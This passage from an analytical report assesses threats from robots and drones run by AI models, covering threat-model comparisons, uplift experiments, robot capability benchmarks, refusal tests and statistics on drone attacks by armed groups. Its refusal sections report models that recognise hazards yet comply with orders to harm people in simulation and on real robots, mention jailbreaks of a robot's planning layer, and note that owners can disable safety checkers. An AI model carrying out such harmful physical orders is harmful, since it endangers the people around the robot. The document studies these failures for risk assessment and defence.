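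Li and colleagues use five layers: perception; cognition; planning; action and interaction; and the "agentic system" (memory and tool use). This describes what can go wrong inside the AI in more detail, but the middleware and the cloud don't have their own layers. For each kind of attack, they list a technical effect and a real-world danger, but no actors or motives. For instance, a jailbreak of the planning layer bypasses a safety constraint and may lead the robot to carry out a prohibited action.

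Their survey does contain evidence about what an attacker would need. One table lists 29 attacks on machine vision. The attacker has full access to the AI model in 20 of them, and 15 alter the digital image rather than the physical scene. An owner who runs an openly available model has full access to it, but a stranger trying to interfere with somebody else's robot may not.

The engineering approach suits designers, but it is less useful for deciding which attacks to worry about. A list of vulnerabilities can make a flaw of only academic interest look as important as one that a criminal could already use.

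### Models that start from known groups

Terrorism researchers usually begin with people who have already tried to do harm. A framework for drone terrorism from March 2025 sorts the advantages that violent groups could gain into scale, speed and range:

- Scale means how many drones a group can obtain and how many it can use together.
- Speed includes both flight speed and the time it takes to spot a target and act.
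- Range is how far the drone can fly and how far away its operator can be.

An advance in any of the three matters more if it allows more harm or would surprise defenders more. Falling prices and easier controls increase all three.

The framework also includes a theory of how groups learn. In this theory, terrorists use drones in much the same ways for long periods, with short bursts of change in between. In the mid-2010s, the Islamic State turned large numbers of shop-bought drones into weapons, and other groups copied it for years. The framework predicts that the war in Ukraine will set off another burst, because violent groups can watch and imitate what the armies do.

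The evidence of intent is much stronger for this model than for the others, because named organisations have bought drones, trained people to use them and carried out attacks. The evidence of capability is more mixed, because part of it comes from armies. The Islamic State held cities with factories and universities, recruited specialists and ran an international supply network. The Houthis in Yemen have had Iran's help. A small cell lacks these resources and would struggle to sustain a long campaign, although it might stockpile enough drones for a single attack.

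The framework also treats capability as partly a result of intent. A group might spend money on long-range drones if it wants to strike a distant country, but it has little reason to if its enemies are local. Cox warned about this kind of dependence, but here it helps analysts narrow down which groups are likely to seek a given machine.

AI plays a smaller part in this model than in the others. In early 2025, humans still piloted the vast majority of drones in Ukraine, and self-coordinating groups of drones had not really appeared. The model's evidence therefore mostly concerns remotely piloted machines. It supports the view that some groups would use better drones if they could get them, but it has little bearing on walking robots or hijacked cars.

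Police forces have started to make similar forecasts for crime. In December 2025, the innovation lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, published a study of how unmanned systems may change crime and policing, which Riehle (2026) summarises in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. According to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, Europol found that criminal organisations and terrorists were using wartime advances in drones, with help from 3D printing, cryptocurrency and encrypted messaging. It also found drone pilots who sell their services online. Hiring a pilot is a simpler way for criminals to get skills they lack than the AI "robot hijacker for hire" that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, and it needs no AGI. Europol also reported more drones around airports, which is harder to interpret because a count of flights does not separate saboteurs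 from careless hobbyists.

### How the models compare

| Model | Actors | Main weakness | Evidence of capability | Evidence of intent | If no actor had intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer and colleagues | Individuals, groups, states, rogue AGI | Remote access to robots already in place | Market projections and scenarios | Possible motives | Most attacks drop out; many controls remain |
| Perlo and colleagues | Unnamed attackers, officials, companies | Jailbreaks and misleading inputs | Military systems and laboratory work | None for attacks with civilian robots | Deliberate harm drops out; accidents and most economic risks remain |
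| Feng and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Unspecified | Flaws in each layer | Technical experiments | None | The flaws remain |
| Physical AI Safety Institute | Malicious users, hackers, developers | AI models that run on the robot | Investment and expected progress | None for misuse of robots | Misalignment and accidents remain |
| Scale, speed and range | Named violent groups | Cheap drones and patchy defences | Past attacks and the war in Ukraine | Attacks, purchases and plots | The model loses its subject |

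If a thorough investigation found nobody who wanted to injure people with a robot, the engineering surveys would need no correction, since a flaw exists whether or not anyone means to use it. The RAND table would lose every human actor but keep a rogue AGI, for those who consider it likely. Safe design and a reliable shutdown would still be worth having because of accidents. Bans on particular features would be much harder to justify, because they cost the most and the case for them depends more on a deliberate attack. The drone framework would no longer hold, but such a finding is least likely there because the groups it covers have already shown their intent.

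## What can robots run by general AI models do, and do they refuse harmful orders?

Most published threat models assume that people with no training in robotics will soon be able to get a robot to carry out tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a harmless version of this in August 2025. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and each other.

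Both teams began by steering the robot dog with the manufacturer's controls. Then they had to stop using those controls, connect their computers to the robot, read data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that maps the surroundings), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to write software that would make the robot find the ball and bring it back with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. However, the team without Claude was quicker at writing the steering program and at tracking the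 robot's position. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around. The Claude team also nearly caused an accident when it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds while the other team's table was less than five metres away.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a second phase of *Project Fetch* in June 2026, this time with no human programmers. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt and approved the commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

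| Who did the programming | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The best Claude model of August 2025 could not connect to the robot unaided. Opus 4.7 did so easily, but it also failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control the ball well enough to get it there. People had managed this with the handheld controls after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience had programmed the robot to do it. Ilie and colleagues ran only three trials, and they did not ask the model to create the low-level control that keeps a walking robot upright, which the manufacturer had supplied.

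### What this says about a malicious novice

The 2025 experiment was an uplift study, in which researchers give an AI system to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. To assess misuse, an analyst would want to know how many more people could complete an attack with the system than without it, but Project Fetch mostly measured how much faster people finished a harmless job. Saving three hours would help an attacker only if lack of time was preventing the attack.

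The trouble with the connection is more informative, because the team without Claude might have got no further that day without the hint. Someone who can't get past one step gains nothing from being quick at the next, so the finding that Claude halved the time may understate its help at the step where it mattered most.

The sample is too small for a firm estimate, however. There was only one team on each side, so the Claude team would have had an even chance of being faster if Claude had made no difference. Even with three teams on each side, all three Claude teams would beat all three others by luck one time in 20. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and adds that its staff use Claude every day, so the team that lost access was unusually disoriented. The gap would probably have been smaller among people new to AI.

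The second phase partly avoids this problem. If the model does the programming alone, the user only has to plug in a cable and approve commands, so it hardly matters whether Anthropic's staff resemble the novices an analyst is worried about. But the user still needs physical access to the robot, so the result applies to attackers who own the robot, not to hijackers. The experiment also did not test whether Claude would refuse harmful orders, because nobody gave it any.

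A malicious novice could also use the controls that came with the robot, which worked better than any program in either phase for sending a robot dog across a room in plain view. AI adds more when the attacker wants to operate from somewhere else or use more robots than one person can steer.

### Demonstrations and reliable work

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or about 25 kilometres an hour (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record*). The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The winning robot in 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and only six of that year's 20 teams finished (UNB, *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon record in Beijing race*, 2026).

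The winning robot navigated the course autonomously. The organisers said about 40 per cent of the robots did so, while people steered the rest by remote control, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). A remotely controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but lost under scoring rules that weighted the results.

The course had more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), but Humanoid.guide's *Honor's Lightning wins Beijing half marathon robot race in China* describes the route as mapped in advance. It also notes that the published account omits the full support arrangements and how much of the perception and planning ran on the robot itself. The race is good evidence that a humanoid's motors, joints and power supply can sustain such a speed for most of an hour, but poor evidence that the same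 robot could enter an unfamiliar building, find a particular person and harm them.

Robots in everyday use mostly do simpler things. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed autonomous robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI, and found that robots already deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure commercially. In some warehouses, robots also pick up and move items with over 99 per cent reliability. Robots did most other manual tasks only in the laboratory, where they typically took three to ten times as long as people.

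Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. For example, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, taking about five times as long as a person would. It did not show the robot opening any other door, and the robot's success rate averaged around 52 per cent across the set of challenges that included the key. Laundry folding and tidying were the only household tasks that robots managed in homes they had not seen before. A warehouse operator can make up for poor transfer by arranging everything around the robot, but an attacker usually has to deal with the target as it is.

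A drone experiment shows how a single failure in an unfamiliar space can spoil a task that a model otherwise does well. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, AI models had to write software for a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them, an ability that could help a rescue team or a stalker. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, split the job into five parts and tested 15 models in simulation against software that its own staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching or beating the staff's software on four parts but falling well short on the other, which was building a map of the office from video. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's software did, but it also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

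Those four successes were the model's best results from ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 met the standard on three parts. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models can do a task consistently about six months after they can first do it once. An attacker practising in private can keep the best of ten runs, but one with a single chance before an alarm goes off should expect the average. The tests used slow flights in a single office with few people, so performance in a crowd or outdoors could be quite different.

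### Hands, legs and numbers

The strongest general model at handling objects in these tests was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let it choose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot, with no specialist robot model in between. It averaged 22.48 per cent success over 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, ahead of all 40 specialist models on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.34 per cent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 managed 0.88 per cent with the same controls. However, Astra had written descriptions of the tasks that the specialists had not received.

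Astra was much better at understanding tasks than at carrying them out precisely, a difference its average score doesn't show. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time at pushing a shape into position and at arranging numbers to make the largest value, tasks on which every specialist scored below 5 per cent. On the group of tasks that needed precision, it scored 4 per cent, against 20 per cent for one of the specialists. It never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, and it poured liquid into a cup successfully 4 per cent of the time. While reaching for a block, it knocked over the tower it was building. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on real robots, and some of its movements damaged equipment. Larchenko and colleagues got higher scores from Astra, but on 14 household tasks chosen because it did well on them.

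In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a range of robot bodies. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation to let the models think. Controlling the joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds. They did much better when a ready-made controller handled the balance and the model only chose where to walk. With this setup on a four-legged robot, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation and spatial tasks. Such controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so an attacker would not need an AI model that can work out how to walk. Poor dexterity and poor navigation will probably remain obstacles for longer.

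Nobody has a reliable count of how many humanoids are in use. The figures that exist are for shipments, and they disagree by a factor of two for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | More than 19,000 from China, or 77.9 per cent of the world total |
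| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese companies |
| A second Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 from China, or 97 per cent of the world total |

The IDC figures come from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and imply a world total of a little over 24,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the two Western estimates and the alliance's, and reports that Agibot and Unitree account for about three-quarters of the market. The highest count comes from Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, who write that the industry has moved from small trials to routine use. 廖 (2026) reports the same figure in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, but describes robots on trial factory lines.

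A shipped robot may be in regular use, in a university laboratory or in storage. Cost probably keeps many of them from regular work. An Anthropic index rates robots as able to do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but as cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent. One humanoid would be enough for a single assault, but tens of thousands are too few for the robot insurgencies in Vermeer and colleagues' table.

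### Refusing in words

Older models often failed to decline harmful requests even in text, although developers train chatbots to do so and a robot using the same model might be expected to do the same. In November 2025, King's College London announced the publication of a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham in *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. The researchers described everyday settings to language models, such as helping an older person at home, and asked about robot tasks that involved injury, abuse or crime.

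Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent or steal credit card details.

Approving a task is easier than carrying it out, and the study's first version dates from 2024, so its models are well behind current ones. Its tasks are still valuable because the team based them partly on FBI reports about people who abuse others with technology, for instance by stalking them with tracking tags or spy cameras. The other refusal tests in this section start from hazards, while this one starts from things people are known to do to each other, which makes it easier to imagine who would give the order.

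Current models refuse unsafe requests considerably more often in a chat than when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks, first as text and then with control of a two-armed robot. The models refused 73 per cent of the text requests. In simulation, they refused 19 per cent when they saw through the robot's cameras and directed its grippers. On the real robot, with the same type of control, six of the models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

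One possible explanation is that the text named the dangerous objects, while the robot's cameras only showed them. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated robot's model the same list of objects. Refusal stayed at 18 per cent, so a lack of information was not the main reason. But most of these tests resemble accidents more than misuse, because four of the five instructions sound innocent, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. The fifth indirectly asked for a stabbing, with a baby doll as the target. On the real robot, the models refused that instruction in 70 of 118 trials. Some refused because they suspected the doll was a real infant, so the result may not apply to a person they can clearly see.

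### Knowing the risk and acting anyway

LBJ-Bench, a larger test from November 2026, measures separately whether a model recognises a danger and whether it refuses to cause it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 91 hazardous and 12 safe household scenes, all simulated. The hazards cover fire, heat, collisions, electricity, poisoning and damage to property, and none of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely. The software records harm if, for instance, a knife touches a baby, even if the model stops afterwards.

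Twelve of the models tested were vision-language agents, general models that look at the scene and choose among simple robot movements. In a separate test, they controlled nothing and only judged whether carrying out an instruction would be risky. Ten of the twelve called more than 87 per cent of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70 per cent of episodes when they controlled the robot. Across all twelve, the agents refused in 27.3 per cent of episodes, failed at the task in 35.3 per cent and caused harm in 37.4 per cent.

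The other eight were vision-language-action models, which cannot refuse in words, so Chang and colleagues counted keeping still as a refusal. Only one model ever kept still, in 4.4 per cent of its hazardous episodes, and it completed none of the safe tasks either.

The scenes also differ in how openly the instruction reveals the danger. In 34 scenes the instruction sounds harmless and only the image shows the danger, as when someone asks the robot to close a microwave and a cat is in the way. In another 30 the instruction hints at the danger, and in the remaining 27 it states it, for example by telling the robot to put a knife on a baby. These 27 bear most directly on misuse, because a user could not give such an order without knowing it was harmful, while in the other scenes the user may not have noticed the danger.

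The table compares some of the models, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Safe tasks completed | Hazards called risky | Refused, all hazards | Refused, harm stated | Caused harm, harm stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.7 | 87.9 | 72.2 | 90.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.0 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 88.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 89.0 | 56.8 | 61.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.4 | 95.6 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 42.0 |
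| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8 | 90.5 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 92.7 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| π0.5 (action model) | 19.4 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 20.6 |
| π0.5 after more training | 38.9 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 28.4 |

Agents do better when the wording of an order reveals the harm. Pooled across the twelve agents, refusals rise from 18.2 per cent in scenes with innocent wording to 37.4 per cent in scenes where the wording reveals the harm, and harm falls from 49.7 to 25.2 per cent. The agents differ widely, though. The best two refuse about nine in ten of these orders, while DeepSeek's model causes harm more than half the time. The scores come from reworded instructions, some of them less explicit than the originals, but rewording changed the overall results little.

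A low harm rate can also be a sign of incompetence. Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate in the last column, but it refused almost nothing and completed only one safe task in twelve. The action models did little harm for the same reason. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 further, using only harmless examples, it completed twice as many safe tasks, and its overall harm rate rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent. A robot that does little harm because it is incompetent will become more dangerous as it improves, unless it also learns to refuse harmful orders.

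The gap between judging and acting is real, but the scores may overstate it. Asking whether an instruction is risky prompts the model to look for a risk. The judgement test also used only hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. When Chang and colleagues reminded the agents that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3 to 36.6 per cent. These findings suggest a good part of the problem is inattention, which developers can probably reduce.

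Inattention is a less convincing explanation when the order itself describes the injury. The worse results from the other 64 scenes also matter for misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm can give an innocent-sounding order in a dangerous scene. All the tests took place in simulation, where a burner has no heat and the software checks only whether the dangerous arrangement has come about.

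### Teaching a robot to refuse

If an action model does not hand a knife to a baby, it may have refused, or it may have tried and dropped the knife. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each unsafe scene with a safe one that needs almost the same movements, such as inserting an object into an electrical socket and inserting it into a harmless slot. A model that completes both has the skill for the task but lacks the judgement to avoid the unsafe version.

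Chen and colleagues trained four action models on safe examples only and tested them on ten pairs of scenes. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the unsafe ones. The strongest model, π0, had a final success rate of 36 per cent on safe tasks and 33 per cent on unsafe ones. The researchers also recorded how often a robot reached the point just before the harm became hard to avoid, whether or not it then completed the task. On unsafe tasks, π0 reached that point 61 per cent of the time, so many of its harmless outcomes happened only because it fumbled with the gripper.

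The same thing happened with a real robot arm, using harmless stand-ins and a soft mannequin for the baby. Across five kinds of task, π0 completed 46.0 per cent of the safe orders and 39.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. It did best at handing things to the mannequin, succeeding 89 times in 100 with safe objects and 82 times in 100 with a dangerous one.

Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they mixed in an equal number of training examples in which the robot approaches an unsafe task and backs away. On the real arm, this cut unsafe completions from 198 in 500 trials to 2 in 500, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation, the remaining failures came mostly where the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked alike. The tests used the same kinds of scene as the training examples, which makes refusal easier than it would be with an unfamiliar type of hazard.

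The other remedy left the robot's model unchanged and added a separate AI model that checked each order against the camera image and halted the arm if it judged the order unsafe. It caught 77 per cent of unsafe scenes on average and wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no cases of property damage or loss, so it would have missed an order to throw away another person's valuables.

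Refusal training and the checker both protect people from careless users and from malicious users who cannot alter the robot's software. An owner who runs the model on their own computer could leave out the training or switch off the checker. The Physical AI Safety Institute is worried about this weakness, which better training data won't fix.

### From a vulnerability to an attack

Researchers have also got robots controlled by language models to accept orders they should refuse, and security researchers have taken control of commercial robots. Together with the refusal tests, this work shows that the robots are vulnerable and that a model's good behaviour in a chat is not a reason to trust it with a robot.

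In all the experiments above, however, researchers or their colleagues gave the orders, to machines they had permission to use. The real-arm tests in HazardArena had an operator beside an emergency stop. None of this work identifies anyone who wants to hurt people with a robot, or shows how such a person would get one close to a victim without interference. Chatbots can produce attack plans without a robot, which raises a separate question about intent.

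How much protection refusals give also depends on the attacker. Of the scenes that Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each refused with the original wording, each model still refused at least 92 per cent when the wording was vaguer. A person who lost their temper and shouted an order at a household robot running one of these models would probably be refused, and might calm down before finding another way. Someone who planned ahead could look for a model that refuses less, so for determined attackers the lowest refusal rate among capable models matters more than the average. DeepSeek's model completed 77.8 per cent of the safe tasks and refused only 18.5 per cent of the orders that stated the harm.

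Even a fully obedient robot helps an attacker only if it can do something that simpler means cannot. An attacker in the same room as the victim gains little from a robot arm that drops the knife or takes five times as long as a person to open a door. Armed groups have already used remotely piloted drones to attack from a distance, and these drones contain no language model that might refuse. An attacker who exploited a flaw shared by many robots could control more machines than any group could buy, but the tests here involved one robot at a time.

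The advantage is easier to see for the offences in the King's College London study. A robot that is already in the home, can move about unattended and carries a camera would suit a stalker or an abusive partner, and it would not need to handle objects precisely. Current robots are much closer to doing this than to carrying out a complicated assault in an unfamiliar building, so on capability alone, surveillance and intimidation of one person look like the nearer danger.

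## How have armed groups used drones, and with what death toll?

Armed groups have been attacking with drones for about twenty years, a far longer record of misuse than exists for any other machine that AI might direct. In 2006, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel, and Israeli fighter jets shot down all three. According to *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), nobody recorded another such attack for eight years. The number of non-state groups with at least one drone attack then rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*.

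Haugstvedt, a researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, collected incidents from news alerts, an existing terrorism database, conflict maps and social media. He found 1,122 attacks with armed drones by violent non-state actors between 2006 and 2023. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 of them and the Islamic State 257. Of all 1,122 attacks, 91.3 per cent took place in the Middle East and North Africa.

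Military targets accounted for 50.5 per cent of the attacks. The target is unknown in another 24.6 per cent, mostly because defenders intercepted the drone before it reached its target. The Houthis attacked a wider range of targets than other groups did. They carried out every recorded attack on commercial shipping and 88.2 per cent of those on civilian airports.

Haugstvedt concludes that these groups do not actively seek mass casualties with drones. His figures fit that reading, but also a simpler one, that most of the groups were at war with an army and attacked it. Groups with other enemies behave differently. His later study of 44 incidents involving Mexican cartels, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), finds that cartels hit civilians and private property far more often than the Islamic State or the Houthis did.

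Groups used a single drone in 79 per cent of attacks, but the true share may be lower because Haugstvedt recorded one drone unless a report indicated more. About half the attacks (50.8 per cent) reached their target, and defenders stopped 37.3 per cent. The Houthis carried out the two largest, with 17 and 14 drones, and defenders reportedly intercepted every drone in both.

### Deaths per attack

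Haugstvedt found a death toll for 623 of the incidents. Those incidents killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. Two attacks, at Marib in Yemen and Homs in Syria, account for 200 of those deaths. Without them, the average falls to 0.47.

On the same figures, at most 296 of the 623 attacks with a known toll (48 per cent) killed anyone. That assumes each of the other 294 deaths happened in a separate attack. Some attacks killed several people, so the real share must be lower, and most of these attacks killed nobody.

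Other researchers have counted by different rules. The Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC), which compiles statistics for the US State Department, recorded 810 drone attacks by non-state groups between 2018 and September 2024. Cubukcu (2024) reports that they killed an estimated 1,300 people and injured 1,500. GTTAC counts an attack only if it has a political, economic, religious or social goal, aims to coerce or intimidate a wider audience, and falls outside international humanitarian law by targeting non-combatants, though some attacks on soldiers still meet these criteria.

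In *Analyzing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Drone) Attacks*, Tilley, Shapovalov and colleagues (2026) searched Global Terrorism Database records up to 2020 and found 173 attacks and 92 deaths. Civilians were the most common target, at 43.9 per cent, while military targets made up 26.5 per cent, so the finding that armed groups mostly aim at soldiers depends on the dataset used.

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a university centre funded by the US government, counted 221 drone attacks by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico from 2021 to 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that 27 of these attacks killed a total of 77 people.

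| Count | Period | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack | Share that killed anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugstvedt | 2006–2023 | 1,122 (toll known for 623) | 494 | 0.79 | At most 48% |
| GTTAC | 2018–September 2024 | 810 | About 1,300 | About 1.6 | Not given |
| Tilley and colleagues | To 2020 | 173 | 92 | 0.53 | At most 53% |
| NCITE (Mexico only) | 2021–2025 | 221 | 77 | 0.35 | 12% |

The Mexican drone attacks that caused deaths killed nearly three people each on average, but killing was often not the purpose. In March 2024, the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 attacks within 72 hours. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) describes the campaign as meant to intimidate civilians and drive them from their homes, harm that a death toll mostly leaves out.

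GTTAC's average number of deaths per attack is twice Haugstvedt's, and the higher figure comes from attacks not attributed to the Houthis. GTTAC records 326 Houthi attacks and 249 deaths from them, or 0.76 per attack. The other 484 attacks killed roughly 1,050 people, more than two each. This is likely because drones were often used alongside other weapons. Haugstvedt warns that many attacks in his data also involved rockets or missiles, so the deaths can't be attributed to drones alone.

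### Why the counts cannot be added together

Adding the totals would count many attacks twice. Haugstvedt drew partly on the Global Terrorism Database, the source Tilley and colleagues used, and both he and GTTAC include the attack at Marib. The definition of a single attack also varies between counts. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a monitoring organisation whose records NCITE used for Mexico, treats all the drone strikes on one place in one day as a single event. It records strikes made during a battle under "battles", so a search for drone strikes would miss them.

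Counts of drone attacks can differ widely, as they do for Myanmar. Haugstvedt counted 27 attacks there up to the end of 2023. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups between December 2021 and mid-2025. The later end date explains part of the difference, but Haugstvedt's standard of proof probably explains more of it. For Mexico, for example, he excluded attacks that officials had announced without details, because he could not verify the date, place and target.

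Governments and monitors can report very different numbers of drone attacks for the same country and year. For Colombia in 2025, ACLED recorded 149 and the defence ministry 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Both counts rose steeply from almost nothing in 2023, so the upward trend is much more certain than the totals.

Percentages of a world total are especially doubtful. NCITE's researchers said that the 221 Mexican attacks were about 13 per cent of all drone attacks by organisations that the United States designates as terrorist. But in 136 of those attacks, nobody has identified the group responsible, so some of the attackers may not belong to a designated organisation.

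### The deadliest attacks

In January 2020, the Houthis reportedly attacked a military camp in Marib, Yemen, with missiles and drones. Haugstvedt gives 111 dead and 30 wounded on 20 January, while Cubukcu gives 79 dead and 150 wounded on 18 January, during evening prayers. Neither separates the deaths by weapon. A missile usually carries a much larger warhead than a small drone, so the drones may well have killed few of the victims.

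On 5 October 2023, an attack hit a graduation ceremony at a military college in Homs. Haugstvedt records at least 89 dead and over 300 wounded, again from drones and missiles together. Vision of Humanity mentions only drones, reports a similar death toll and at least 240 wounded, and ranks the attack as the third deadliest act of terrorism that year. No group claimed it at the time, and the then Syrian government blamed foreign-backed terrorists. Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible, so including the attack in a dataset of non-state attacks relies on an unproven attribution.

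Strikes of a similar size have since taken place in the war in Sudan. Swissinfo reported that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that belonged to the Sudanese state until it went to war with the army in 2023, attacked the city of Port Sudan with drones in May 2025. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children, after repeated strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi on 4 December 2025. Sudanese officials blamed the RSF. If they were right, the RSF killed more people in Kalogi than died in the Homs attack, but it did so in a series of strikes and with an army's resources, so Kalogi is poor evidence of what a small group could do.

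*Drone terror rising* (2026), an article in ADF, a magazine that US Africa Command publishes, describes two attacks in Mali by the al-Qaeda affiliate Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) as drone attacks. One killed more than 100 soldiers at a base in Boulikessi, and the other killed 41 at Dioura in May 2025. JNIM often sends drones in alongside fighters on the ground, and the article does not say how many of the soldiers died from the drones. Attributing all the deaths to drones would greatly overstate how deadly the drones were.

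In all these cases, people were crowded together in a known place and defenders failed to stop the attack. Where defences worked, drones killed very few people. Cubukcu counts more than 90 drone attacks on Israel by Iran-backed groups in the year or so after October 2023, and says they killed one person in Israel.

### The rise in Africa

In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two explosives on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither went off, according to Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. They obtained unpublished ACLED figures that show 187 JNIM drone attacks by mid-November 2026. Including attacks by its separatist ally, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), the total is 235 across four West African countries.

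Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times the number in 2024. ADF attributes more than half of them to JNIM and the FLA. An earlier count by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, found just over 30 attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82 per cent of them in the last four months of that period.

The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt the Russian forces in Mali, trained the group's members on a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. About ten months later, the group made its first attack with drones that crash into their targets. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. Other groups seem to have had less help. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center told ADF that African extremists' drone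 work was "mostly homegrown" and that they could learn about Ukraine from YouTube and Instagram.

### Islamic State West Africa Province

Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which split from Boko Haram and fights around Lake Chad, is the best-described case of a group building up its own drone capability. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African think tank, had warned that the group was testing delivery drones as weapons. ISS later reported that ISWAP carried out its first known armed drone attack on 24 December 2024, sending four drones against soldiers and injuring at least five.

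In November 2026, the institute published a longer study by its researcher Taiwo Adebayo, based on interviews with former fighters and security officials. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones* (2026) reports that the study found ISWAP had moved from looting drones to making them on a commercial scale, in its own workshops and with specialist operators. allAfrica's *Iswap Uses Drones, Satellite Technology to Sustain Operations* (2026) reports the same study slightly differently, with the workshops fitting explosives to drones the group has bought, which takes much less industrial skill than making them.

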